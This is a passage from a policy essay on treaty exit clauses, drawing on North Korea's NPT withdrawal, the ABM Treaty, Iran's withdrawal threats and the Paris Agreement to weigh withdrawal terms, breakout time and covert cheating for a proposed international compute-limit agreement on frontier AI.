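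The plutonium freeze lasted about eight years, but both governments neglected other parts of the bargain. *Compliance Assessment of North Korean and U.S. Obligations Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty*, by the American research institute IEER, counts the U.S. Nuclear Posture Review of December 2001 as a violation because it named North Korea as a possible target. A month later President George W. Bush placed the country in an "axis of evil". Work on the promised reactors was slow. In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. North Korean officials later denied making the admission.

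The agreement then fell apart within weeks. Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Breakthrough in North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (2003) and the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities* between them give this order of events:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 2002 | The consortium responsible for the reactors suspends fuel oil shipments |
| December 2002 | North Korea cuts the IAEA's seals and obstructs its cameras |
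| 27 December 2002 | North Korea orders the inspectors out, and they leave on 31 December |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls on North Korea to comply with its safeguards agreement |
| 10 January 2003 | North Korea announces its withdrawal |
| 12 February 2003 | The IAEA's board refers the case to the Security Council |
| 26 February 2003 | An American official reports that the Yongbyon reactor is running again |
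| 9 April 2003 | The Security Council meets and takes no action |
| 10 April 2003 | Three months have passed since the announcement |

The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* reproduces the government's statement, which declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of the withdrawal. North Korea reasoned that the moratorium had suspended its 1993 notice one day short of the full three months, so ending the moratorium would let the withdrawal take effect on 11 January. It also said it was now free of its safeguards agreement.

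Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, replied the same day that a withdrawal under Article X takes effect only after three months. On that reading North Korea left on 10 April 2003. Du Preez and Potter, writing two days before that date, call this the generally held view. The three governments that keep the treaty's official records (the United States, Russia and Britain) had not yet issued a statement on the matter when they wrote.

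North Korea's calculation of the notice period is also open to challenge. It renewed a notice whose stated grounds were a military exercise and an inspection dispute from 1993, but it justified its withdrawal by events that came years later. If the grounds were new, the other parties could reasonably argue that the notice was new too and that its three months began in January 2003.

Kirgis raises the possibility, which he treats as uncertain, that the three months' notice is a promise and not a condition for a valid withdrawal. This reading would help North Korea, because a state that broke the promise might still be out of the treaty at once. Any other state that could show harm from the missing notice would in theory be entitled to reparation.

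North Korea's published statement on its 2003 withdrawal gave several reasons, although Bunn and Rhinelander suggest that the country apparently felt no need to give any. North Korea accused the United States of seeking to "stifle" it, described the IAEA as a tool of that policy, and claimed that Washington had abandoned its 1993 commitments to end its nuclear threat and hostility. A letter to the treaty's parties also cited the "axis of evil" speech and the US policy of pre-emptive strikes. The tone hardened after the invasion of Iraq. On 6 April the foreign ministry said the war showed that inspections lead to attack and that only a "tremendous military deterrent force" could protect the country.

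In its January statement, North Korea also said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons "at this stage." This is hard to reconcile with its stated grounds for withdrawal. If it meant to keep observing the treaty's main prohibition, leaving would mainly free it from inspections. A body with the authority to test good faith could have asked how inspections endangered the country's supreme interests, but Article X gave nobody that authority.

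### The Security Council's response

The IAEA's board sent the case to the Security Council by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. On 19 February the Council passed it to experts for study. The plant at Yongbyon held about 8,000 spent fuel rods, and governments that disagreed on much else accepted that reprocessing them would yield enough plutonium for weapons within months.

At a February summit of the Non-Aligned Movement, which then had 116 member states, North Korea's delegation reportedly persuaded the other members to drop a call for it to reverse its decision to withdraw. The final declaration only "noted the withdrawal".

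The Council discussed the matter in private on 9 April, one day before the three-month notice period ended. Its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". China and Russia had blocked a critical statement the day before. The United States also contributed to the weak result. According to du Preez and Potter, it put the item on the agenda but did not press for action. North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. China preferred negotiation and hosted a series of talks, which grew to include six countries.

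If the notice period failed to produce a response, the reasons were mainly political. The IAEA had been reporting problems for a decade, and by 10 April the Security Council had had a formal referral for eight weeks. More time would have helped only if it had changed the positions of China, Russia and the United States.

Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, which restricted trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxury items. It also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. According to the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (KAS), inspectors returned in 2007 to oversee a freeze at Yongbyon, and North Korea asked them to leave in 2009. By November 2021 it had conducted six tests and had an estimated 40 to 50 warheads. The Council imposed these penalties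 for testing a weapon and imposed none for leaving the treaty. It could have treated the test as a threat to the peace whether or not North Korea was still a member.

### Is North Korea still a party?

North Korea dates its withdrawal from the treaty to 11 January 2003, while many others date it to 10 April. Some argue that it never validly left, either because its notice was defective or because a state violating the treaty cannot escape it by withdrawing. Article X does not bar a state in violation from withdrawing, and Germany's 2004 proposal that the parties agree on such a bar suggests that existing law did not clearly contain one.

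The dispute was still active at the treaty's review conference in 2026. AFP's *North Korea says not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026) quotes Kim Song, the country's UN ambassador, as saying on 7 May that North Korea would not be bound by the treaty "under any circumstances whatsoever". He accused the United States and its partners of groundlessly questioning North Korea's status, and said the country's constitution now enshrines its position as a nuclear-armed state. The Korea Times' *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed* (2026) reports that a vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly in September that this status was permanently fixed "both physically and legally".

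Other governments have not accepted this. After Kim Jong-un and Xi Jinping met and neither publicly mentioned denuclearization, some observers wondered whether China was about to accept it. *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea* (Kim, 2026) reports that the embassy in Seoul responded by citing its ambassador's November statement that the treaty's "authority, continuity and integrity" must be upheld. A South Korean official added that China had never described North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state. The article also cites the UN's count of 191 countries that have joined the treaty, which includes North Korea.

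If North Korea is still a party to the NPT, each of its tests has breached the treaty and the IAEA may still insist on inspections. If it left in 2003, its tests breached the Security Council's resolutions but not the treaty. The Council's demands bind North Korea in either case, which is probably why governments have left the question open for more than twenty years. Doing so lets them refuse to recognize a nuclear-armed North Korea without agreeing on when it left.

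### Did the exit clause make the bomb possible?

Most of the evidence suggests that the clause gave legal form to a choice North Korea had already made. ElBaradei told the IAEA's board in February 2003 that the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. Du Preez and Potter note that it was widely believed to have separated enough plutonium for one or two weapons, though there was no public proof. It cut the seals and expelled the inspectors in December 2002, when even by its own account it was still a party to the treaty. Ari Fleischer, the White House spokesman, called the withdrawal "secondary" to North Korea's reported admission that it was already violating the treaty. A government prepared to do all this would hardly have stopped because the treaty lacked an exit clause. Without the clause, North Korea would have been in plain breach, but the Security Council would have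 faced the same objections from China and Russia.

Membership in the treaty also gave North Korea less technical help than critics sometimes assume. Bunn and Rhinelander report that Soviet assistance began in the 1950s, decades before North Korea joined, that the Yongbyon reactor was a copy of a British one with a published design, and that the uranium probably came from North Korea's own mines. They nonetheless complain that North Korea took advantage of technology from countries that may have relied on its peaceful promises.

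In 1993 the withdrawal clause turned a dispute over two storage sites into an international emergency with a deadline, which worked in North Korea's favour. In 2003 it led governments to spend part of the following months arguing about when North Korea's membership ended and whether exit was an act of sovereignty, when they could have focused on its expulsion of inspectors. The clause also gave North Korea a legal argument that safeguards had lapsed, a problem that later proposals for reforming Article X are meant to solve.

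Du Preez and Potter feared that other states would follow North Korea out of the treaty, and Bunn and Rhinelander warned in 2005 that a departure without serious consequences would encourage more. No state has left since. Japan and South Korea, the neighbours with most to fear, were under American nuclear protection and so had less need for their own weapons. Almost every member has stayed in the NPT for more than fifty years, even though any determined government could satisfy its exit clause, so members must stay mostly for reasons unrelated to the clause.

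For an AI agreement, North Korea is a better lesson about cheating than about lawful exit. Inspectors detected the problem within about a year of gaining access, but the powers that could have acted on their findings did not agree on how. With frontier AI, the worry is instead that a state will obey the rules until it is close to a decisive capability and then leave openly. The closest example in arms control comes from the United States.

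### The United States and the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide missile defences. Its exit clause had almost the same wording as the NPT's but gave the Security Council no role.

President Bush notified Russia on 13 December 2001 that the United States was withdrawing from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which ended on 13 June 2002. He cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the efforts of hostile states and terrorists to obtain long-range missiles. The attacks of 11 September had heightened fears of such threats, but Russia had caused none of the events he cited, and missiles had been spreading for years. As with North Korea, nobody had the power to rule on whether the events met the treaty's test for withdrawal.

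In other respects, the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was the opposite of North Korea's withdrawal. The United States followed the exit clause as written, giving full notice and waiting until the notice period ended. In October 2001, the Pentagon had even postponed some missile-tracking tests that might have violated the treaty. But the United States wanted a capability that the treaty forbade, and two days after the treaty ended, it began work on silos for interceptor missiles in Alaska.

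The American withdrawal did little immediate harm. President Vladimir Putin called it a mistake but did not treat it as a threat to Russia's security, and the two countries signed a new agreement to reduce their warheads in May 2002. Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an earlier arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. The longer-term harm is harder to measure. In 2018 Putin cited the withdrawal when he presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences.

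Six months' notice of the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave Russia time to adjust, but no way to keep the treaty alive. Russia could stay calm because its arsenal was large enough to overwhelm any defence the United States could build for years. A country whose rival leaves an AI agreement might have no comparable protection. American withdrawals from arms control agreements also give other governments an argument. North Korea listed them among its charges in a September 2026 memorandum, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea blames US for 'worse crisis' in nuclear order* (2026).

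### Iran's threats to leave

Iran is the state most likely to follow North Korea out of the NPT, and it has long hinted that it might. Bunn and Rhinelander noted in 2005 that Iranian negotiators sometimes suggested they would withdraw if Europe pressed them too hard over enrichment.

The threats became more concrete after Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. That month, ThePrint reported, the foreign ministry confirmed that members of parliament were preparing a withdrawal bill. When UN sanctions returned in September, a parliamentary commission agreed on a draft, but nothing could proceed without the approval of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to GNA's *Iran takes first steps to exit Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025).

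War broke out on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes across Iran. *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) describes a new bill that Malek Shariati, a member of parliament, introduced weeks before the review conference opened in April. A ceasefire in June lasted less than three weeks, and American strikes resumed in July. On 20 September another member, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, proposed an urgent bill to leave the treaty, arguing that membership now brought Iran only harm.

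Iran has so far kept the option of withdrawal open without using it. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera in September that American and Israeli actions had given Iran grounds to leave the treaty. He added that Iran had not decided whether to do so, that the decision would depend on the United States, and that Iran still followed the late supreme leader's religious ruling on nuclear policy, according to *伊朗尚未決定退出《不擴散核武器條約》* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. In late October Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security committee, declared the legal preparations complete, according to *伊朗议会官员：退出《不扩散核武器条约》计划已准备就绪* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 每经网.

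On 23 November Azizi repeated that parliament would pass the registered bills as soon as the leadership decided, according to the Azerbaijani report *Иран готов экстренно выйти из ДНЯО* (Haqqin.az, 2026). The same day the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said Iran was still a party to the treaty and had not decided to leave. Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026) adds that Rezaei had linked a possible withdrawal to any renewed military action against Iran.

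Iran could meet the wording of Article X more easily than North Korea did, because armed attacks on nuclear facilities are plainly extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter. Its withdrawal would still be suspect, since the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance with safeguards the day before Israel's attack in June 2025. *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by the European Society of International Law, argues that outside the treaty Iran would have the same legal position as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Other states could then no longer challenge the substance of its nuclear programme under the NPT.

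Iran has nevertheless stayed in the treaty, possibly because threatening to leave is more useful to it than leaving. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) take this view, which matches Helfer's cases of states that gave notice, won concessions and remained. If Iran left, it would lose that leverage and might give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again.

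Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian report, records the view of Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, that merely announcing a withdrawal would harm Iran and that it should leave the treaty only once it has a nuclear weapon. He speaks for himself, and the government denies wanting one. A state that followed his advice would have to build the weapon in secret while still a member, so the other parties would receive their three months' notice only after the weapon existed.

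## Why the temptation to leave grows as a state nears frontier capability

Ardestani's advice that Iran should leave the NPT only once it has a weapon follows from a comparison of staying and leaving that any member of such a treaty can make. The benefits of staying are roughly steady, as rivals hold back, trade continues and inspections reassure the neighbours. Leaving is worthwhile only if the state can build what the treaty forbids before the others stop it or match it. A country with no programme has almost no chance of doing so, but its chance grows as it acquires engineers, equipment and experience. At some point leaving becomes the better choice, even if the treaty's text has not changed.

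Frontier AI could increase the temptation to leave because the gain from leaving may be larger. Some people who want an agreement fear that the first state to build a sufficiently capable system would gain a lead that no other state could reverse. Nobody knows whether this is true, but a government's belief that it is true is enough to make leaving look better than staying.

### A worked example

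Suppose, using invented numbers, that membership in an AI agreement is worth 10 to a certain state. If the state leaves and reaches a decisive capability before the others respond, which happens with probability *p*, it ends up with 100. If it fails, it ends up with −20, because it has lost the benefits of membership and provoked its rivals. Leaving is therefore worth 100*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 120*p* − 20, which exceeds 10 when *p* is above 0.25.

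When a state is far from the frontier, *p* is 0.1 and leaving is worth −8, so the state stays. As it nears the frontier, *p* rises to 0.4 and leaving is worth 28, so it leaves.

When this state decides whether to join, it is far from the frontier, with a 30 per cent chance of getting near it later, and staying outside the agreement is worth 12. If members may leave freely, joining is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 28 = 15.4, so the state joins. If the treaty bars exit, joining is worth 10, so it refuses. More than half of the 15.4 comes from the prospect of leaving, so the exit right attracts this state largely by allowing the departure that the agreement is meant to prevent.

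If the drafters instead allow exit on terms that give the others more time to respond, *p* near the frontier falls to 0.2. Leaving is then worth only 4, so the state would stay. It can foresee this when deciding whether to join, so joining is again worth 10 and it again refuses. This is Helfer's trade-off between recruiting members and keeping them.

Higher membership benefits solve the problem under the strict terms. If membership is worth 13, the state joins, because 13 is more than 12, and it has no reason to leave later. With free exit, 13 would not be enough, since 28 is still more.

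A shared danger also removes the temptation to leave. Suppose that leaving near the frontier carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster that harms everybody and is worth −200 to this state. That lowers the value of leaving by 20, from 28 to 8, so the state stays even though it is free to go. The margin is thin, because the state would leave if *p* rose above about 0.42. The danger also removes the reason to join, since a state that never expects to leave values membership at 10, compared with 12 for staying outside. It would join only if the danger made staying outside less attractive too. If it would race whenever it got near the frontier as an outsider, the value of staying outside would fall by 0.3 × 20 = 6, from 12 to 6, and joining would be the better choice.

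| Terms | Value of leaving near the frontier | Does it leave? | Value of joining | Does it join? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free exit | 28 | Yes | 15.4 | Yes |
| No exit | – | No | 10 | No |
| Strict exit terms | 4 | No | 10 | No |
| Strict exit terms, membership worth 13 | 4 | No | 13 | Yes |
| Free exit, one-in-ten chance of disaster | 8 | No | 10 | Only if staying outside is worth less than 10 |

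### What the example leaves out

The example has only one decision-maker, so it ignores the harm that a departure does to the other members, who might not want to admit a state with a 30 per cent chance of leaving to race them. It also assumes that the government knows *p*, but real governments would be guessing, and an overconfident one would leave too early.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. The model gives racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the winner's advantage over the loser, how sure both are that superintelligence is possible, and how bad losing control of it would be compared with the value of winning safely.

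When an AI catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. When it looks milder, both race, and the temptation to do so is greatest when they are almost level, because cutting corners on safety might then decide who wins. In between, either each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, or the leader pauses while the state behind it races, hoping to overtake. So the temptation does not simply rise with capability. A state with a large lead can pause at less risk, and an AI agreement would be under most strain when two of its members were almost level.

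Roussel and colleagues think the room for a mutual pause is limited now but growing, as experts and the public become more worried about losing control. Governments act on the danger they perceive. In the worked example, a government that put the chance of disaster at one in fifty would subtract only 4 from the value of leaving, so it would leave.

The example also holds the agreement's demands constant, although drafters can change them. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (Richardson and Stähler, 2019) models two countries that choose how far to take each other's welfare into account when they set policy. Conditions then change unpredictably, and either country may leave. Because deeper co-operation affects the likelihood of exit, the countries choose a shallower agreement than they would if neither could leave, but never one so shallow that the risk of exit disappears.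 Greater uncertainty can lead them to co-operate more, but only when the risk of exit is already large.

Helfer's argument that the right to leave can encourage deeper commitments need not conflict with Richardson and Stähler's account, because the two make different comparisons. Helfer compares treaties with easier and harder exit terms, while Richardson and Stähler assume that a sovereign state can always leave and ask what it should promise in that case. Their result suggests that drafters worried about departures might set a higher compute limit, so that members have less to gain by leaving the agreement. A higher limit would also permit more of the development that the agreement is meant to prevent.

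### Leaving to win, to answer a rival, or to follow others

The state in the example leaves to win, and strict exit terms suit this case because any delay lowers the state's chance of success. Other members might leave for defensive reasons.

Finke describes a state outside the agreement, once well behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building the facilities. The chips put it on roughly equal footing with the leading members. A member that kept to the limit would lose its lead, so it might leave even if it supported the agreement and did not want to race. Strict exit terms do harm in this case because they delay the members while the outsider continues. Scher and colleagues estimate that an agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement would probably last only a couple of years before the next closest country caught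 up.

The rival may also be a party to the agreement that is secretly violating it. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders could one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. A state in this position may be unable to prove the breach it is responding to.

A government that wants to win has a strong incentive to claim that it is responding to a threat, and an extraordinary-events clause lets it decide for itself whether that threat justifies leaving. But some of the evidence, such as a foreign data centre or chip shipments, would be outside its territory, where other members could look for it. Those members would face the same threat from outside the agreement, so they might agree to loosen the limit for everybody, and then the government would not need to leave alone.

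Members may also leave because others have left. In the example, a state stayed under strict terms because membership was worth 10 and leaving was worth 4. If one departure cuts the value of membership to 2, that state leaves too, even though it is no closer to the frontier. Its exit then makes membership less valuable for the rest. The chain of exits could stop if the first state to leave had such a large lead that the others saw little chance of winning, but they might then leave to limit their losses.

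### Does one withdrawal lead to others?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in 2019 that one state's exit makes it more likely that others will follow. Schmidt builds on this finding in *Damaged Relations*, which counts 572 unilateral exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. The analysis uses only the 222 initial exits, because states may anticipate the later ones. The other 350, about 61 per cent of the total, came after another state had already left.

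The figure does not show that the first departure caused the others, since members may leave a treaty for a shared reason. Many of the labour conventions in Helfer's count, for example, were obsolete. Most exits are also from treaties where leaving gives no state a military or technical lead, so the general rate is weak evidence of how often states would leave a compute limit.

Schmidt also finds that agreements between the state that left and members of the abandoned treaty later fall by 7.9 per cent over seven years. States outside the treaty do not respond in the same way. The damage is larger when the exit attracts more attention, and it spreads to other subjects only when the treaty concerned security or economics, where leaving directly harms those who stay. A departure from an AI agreement would probably meet both conditions. Even so, the effect is small compared with an advantage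 that a government thinks is decisive.

One state's withdrawal does not always lead others to leave. When the United States announced that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, the other parties publicly reaffirmed their commitment, and according to Finke no other state has withdrawn. No state has followed North Korea out of the NPT. But Burundi and the Philippines both left the International Criminal Court, and South Africa and the Gambia nearly did. Russia responded to the end of the ABM Treaty by declaring itself free of START II.

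These cases suggest that whether other states follow a departing one depends on what it can do to them. A country that leaves the Paris Agreement adds to a shared problem, and its neighbours gain little by copying it. Little might also change if a country without an advanced AI industry left an AI agreement. If the United States or China left, the other would face a competitor that was free to race, and would probably not keep to the limit for long.

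A treaty can also make one member's exit end the restraint for everyone. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, notice from any one party ended the treaty for all of them two years later, and Japan gave such notice. A rule like this protects members from having to hold back alone, but it lets any one of them end the agreement.

### How fast a state could break out

Breakout time is how long a state would need to build what the agreement forbids after deciding to do so. In the example, a shorter breakout time means a higher *p*, because the other states have less time to respond. Breakout time is probably shorter for AI than for nuclear weapons.

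A state that wants a bomb must first obtain enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure and seal. North Korea already had a programme under way when it left the NPT, but it still had to reprocess its fuel rods. A compute limit, by contrast, lets members keep using the equipment they would need to break it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, chips remain in monitored facilities and run existing models, but the same chips can train a forbidden one. They acknowledge the objection that this makes breakout time too short, and they write that rebuilding might take a decade or more if countries scrapped the chips and the factories that supply them. They prefer to keep the chips because people can then go on using AI that is already safe and governments are more likely to accept the terms. They rely instead on verification and the will to enforce the agreement, and chip locks could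 lengthen breakout time further.

A state with chips but no suitable building would need longer. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, according to figures Finke cites, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale build would take twelve months.

The gaps between the leading countries are similar in length. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

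A lead of a few months need not mean that the follower would catch up in that time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, there is less and less for the follower to learn from it, and catching up takes 12 months. Gan then supposes that both countries pause and the follower secretly resumes. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months, so the follower can move faster the later it starts:

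| When the follower secretly resumes | Time to reach the leader's frozen level |
| --- | --- |
| Start of the pause | 12 months |
| After 12 months | 8.61 months |
| After 24 months | 5.74 months |

The visible gap between the two countries is the same in every row, so it is a poor guide to how much time the leader has. The leader has less time when the two countries are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause. If the two are level, whichever resumes first takes the lead immediately, and what matters is how long a lead must last to be decisive.

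Gan's inputs are illustrative. The model concerns secret cheating, so it leaves out any notice that a departing state would give, but the growth in computing power would help a state that left openly just as much. In the main scenario, a follower that resumes development at the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. Cheating benefits the follower in that scenario only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to attack or to extract concessions.

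Progress in software also shortens breakout time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for two years, a training run at the limit would achieve what takes nine times as much computation today. Their draft restricts research partly for this reason, but a ban leaves a stock of unused ideas. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that a defector could use the banned techniques to gain a large lead almost instantly, and predicts that more companies and countries will acquire the computing power and software to do this during the 2030s.

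The essay criticizes Plan A, the plan for a US-China deal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Plan A lets computing power grow during the slowdown so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence of the plan by one of its co-authors, concedes that the extra chips could make a renewed race faster and more dangerous than a race that had never slowed.

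A state that left could also keep its trained model after rejoining, as it could after a temporary suspension, and nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control its use as well as the training of new models, which requires more intrusive measures.

Short breakout times help the other members as well as the state that leaves first, because they can usually restart quickly too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements that members only verify with agreements that the chips themselves enforce. The verified kind looks less stable because a member can defect suddenly, but defecting first may also bring less advantage. This reassurance fails if even a brief violation could bring a decisive advantage before anyone responded.

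### Leaving openly or cheating in secret

If a treaty forbade withdrawal, the state in the example would have no lawful way to act on the temptation, but it could still break the rules. Finke warns that a member is more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty, particularly if nobody can switch off its chips from outside.

Suppose strict exit terms cut *p* to 0.2, as before, but a secret project has a 0.3 chance of success because the others notice it later. Cheating is then worth 120 × 0.3 − 20 = 16, more than membership even at 13. When the state decides whether to join, it values membership at 0.7 × 13 + 0.3 × 16 = 13.9, so it joins and plans to cheat if it gets near the frontier. Strict exit terms work in this case only if inspections bring the success rate of a secret project below about 0.28.

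A state that leaves an agreement lawfully at least tells the others what it is doing. Schmidt notes that leaving when it could have cheated may also signal that it respects the rules. A secret project gives no warning, and states that suspect one may have to choose between making a weak accusation and leaving the agreement themselves. Supporters and critics of the AI Futures Project discussed an extreme version of this problem after the scenario came out. One commenter pointed out that if researchers found a very efficient way to build superintelligence and both governments knew it, either could run such systems without the other finding out.

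Secrecy also limits a cheater, which must hide its chips and can use only a few of them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives a median estimate that a well-run Chinese covert project could divert roughly 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and says the figure for an American project is probably similar. A state that left openly could use all its chips. The essay puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent, and the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at 50 per cent. These estimates come from people who designed the plan, and the 50 per cent figure covers many kinds of failure besides lawful exit. They still suggest that drafters should worry at least as much about open collapse as about hidden projects.

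Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's main example, a chance of about 32 per cent of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make complying as attractive as cheating. But a state that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 per cent of the time, so this level of monitoring offers little protection if one success is decisive. As the pause goes on and the time to respond shrinks, the countries must pay for more monitoring, and after month 18.9 it costs more than co-operation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, co-operation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5 at the original monitoring cost. The shared research is the equivalent of raising membership from 10 to 13 in the invented example.

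Detection deters cheating only if the other states would act on it. Gan also runs the model with a much more dangerous race, which has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. In that case, a leader that catches the follower cheating at the start of the pause would rather keep waiting than race, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. The shared danger that kept the state in the agreement in the invented example can therefore also protect a cheat who fears it less.

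Allowing lawful exit would not stop all secret cheating. A state that wants to win has reason to hide its work even if leaving is easy, because announcing its departure alerts everyone else. North Korea had the right to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty throughout its years of non-compliance. The states most likely to use an open exit are those with no need for secrecy, such as a member responding to an outsider's new data centre or one that can no longer accept how the agreement is run. If the treaty barred them from leaving, some would probably stay and obey, and others might start hidden projects that inspectors would have to find.

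## How much notice a departing state must give

A state that openly withdraws from a treaty gives the other parties warning, and the notice period sets how long they have to act on it. The departing state stays bound until the period ends and, as Helfer points out, remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before then.

The other members can use the notice period to bargain with the departing state. If the bargaining works, the state can cancel its notice at any time before it takes effect, under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, which Helfer cites in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019). Talks can be slow, though, and a fixed period limits how long they can run, as Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger point out in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020). The European Union gives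 a departing member two years to settle terms. Britain gave notice in March 2017, needed extensions, and left in January 2020.

Members can also inspect the departing state while they still have a right of entry. In an AI agreement, they would want a final count of its chips and a record of the models it had trained. They would have to prepare as well, perhaps by agreeing on export controls or getting ready to restart their own training. These tasks take different amounts of time, and the two published proposals for AI set different notice periods largely because they are designed for different tasks.

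### Notice periods in existing treaties

The notice periods below come on top of any waiting period.

| Treaty | Waiting period | Notice period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None | 3 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | None | 3 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | None | 90 days |
| New START (2010, now expired) | None | 3 months |
| ABM Treaty (1972, now ended) | None | 6 months |
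| START (1991, now expired) | None | 6 months |
| Ottawa landmine convention (1997) | None | 6 months, longer in wartime |
| Nuclear ban treaty (2017) | None | 12 months, longer in wartime |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | 1 year | 1 year |
| Kyoto Protocol (1997) | 3 years | 1 year |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 3 years | 1 year |

Weapons treaties have the shortest notice periods, even though leaving one can bring a military advantage. Their drafters probably wanted governments to be able to respond quickly to a sudden threat. The nuclear ban treaty requires a year's notice, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so its members gave up little by accepting the longer wait.

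Koremenos and Nau studied the notice periods of 86 agreements. According to Finke, a four-month period falls at the 28th percentile of that sample, so roughly 24 of the agreements require four months or less and about 60 require more.

Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in agreements with an enforcement problem, where each member gains if it stops co-operating while the others carry on. Koremenos later argued in *The Continent of International Law* (2016) that details such as notice periods keep exit clauses from upsetting the co-operation a treaty has achieved. A limit on AI training would have a severe enforcement problem, so this pattern favours a long notice period. The weapons treaties in the table have the same problem, but most of them set notice periods of three or six months.

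Peacock and colleagues tested whether long notice periods deter states from joining treaties, using 619 environmental agreements signed between 1994 and 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements that required more than twelve months' notice, though only about 2 per cent of the agreements did. Just over a quarter required less than twelve months, about 34 per cent required exactly twelve, and about 36 per cent had no notice period. States were also more likely to sign a treaty whose notice period matched those they had already accepted elsewhere, which Peacock and colleagues attributed to officials preferring clauses they know.

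The first result rests on about a dozen treaties and concerns signing, which commits a state to much less than ratifying does. Also, no state gets a lead over its rivals by leaving an environmental treaty. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that governments would refuse an AI agreement merely because it required twelve months' notice, the period their lawyers know best.

A waiting period would be harder to justify, because it would keep every member from leaving during the first years, when some might already be close to the frontier. Under the Paris terms, no member could leave for four years, about twice as long as Scher and colleagues think an outsider might need to catch up. The agreement Finke recommends would last only five years.

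### The American exits from the Paris Agreement

A long delay before exit can limit the effect of a withdrawal, though the outcome can depend heavily on luck, as it did with the Paris Agreement. The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the waiting period prevented his government from giving notice until 4 November 2019. It gave notice that day, and the withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, one day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden moved to rejoin as soon as he took office, and the United States was out of the agreement for only 107 days. Huikuri and Shim conclude that the exit clause essentially muted the effect of the withdrawal.

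The clause did less to restrain American conduct. When Trump announced the withdrawal, he said the United States would stop implementing the Paris Agreement that day, which was easy because the emission targets are not legally binding. The delay kept the country a member for longer and made it simple to return. A compute limit would be binding, and inspectors could see whether a state was still observing it, so the same delay would restrain a departing member more.

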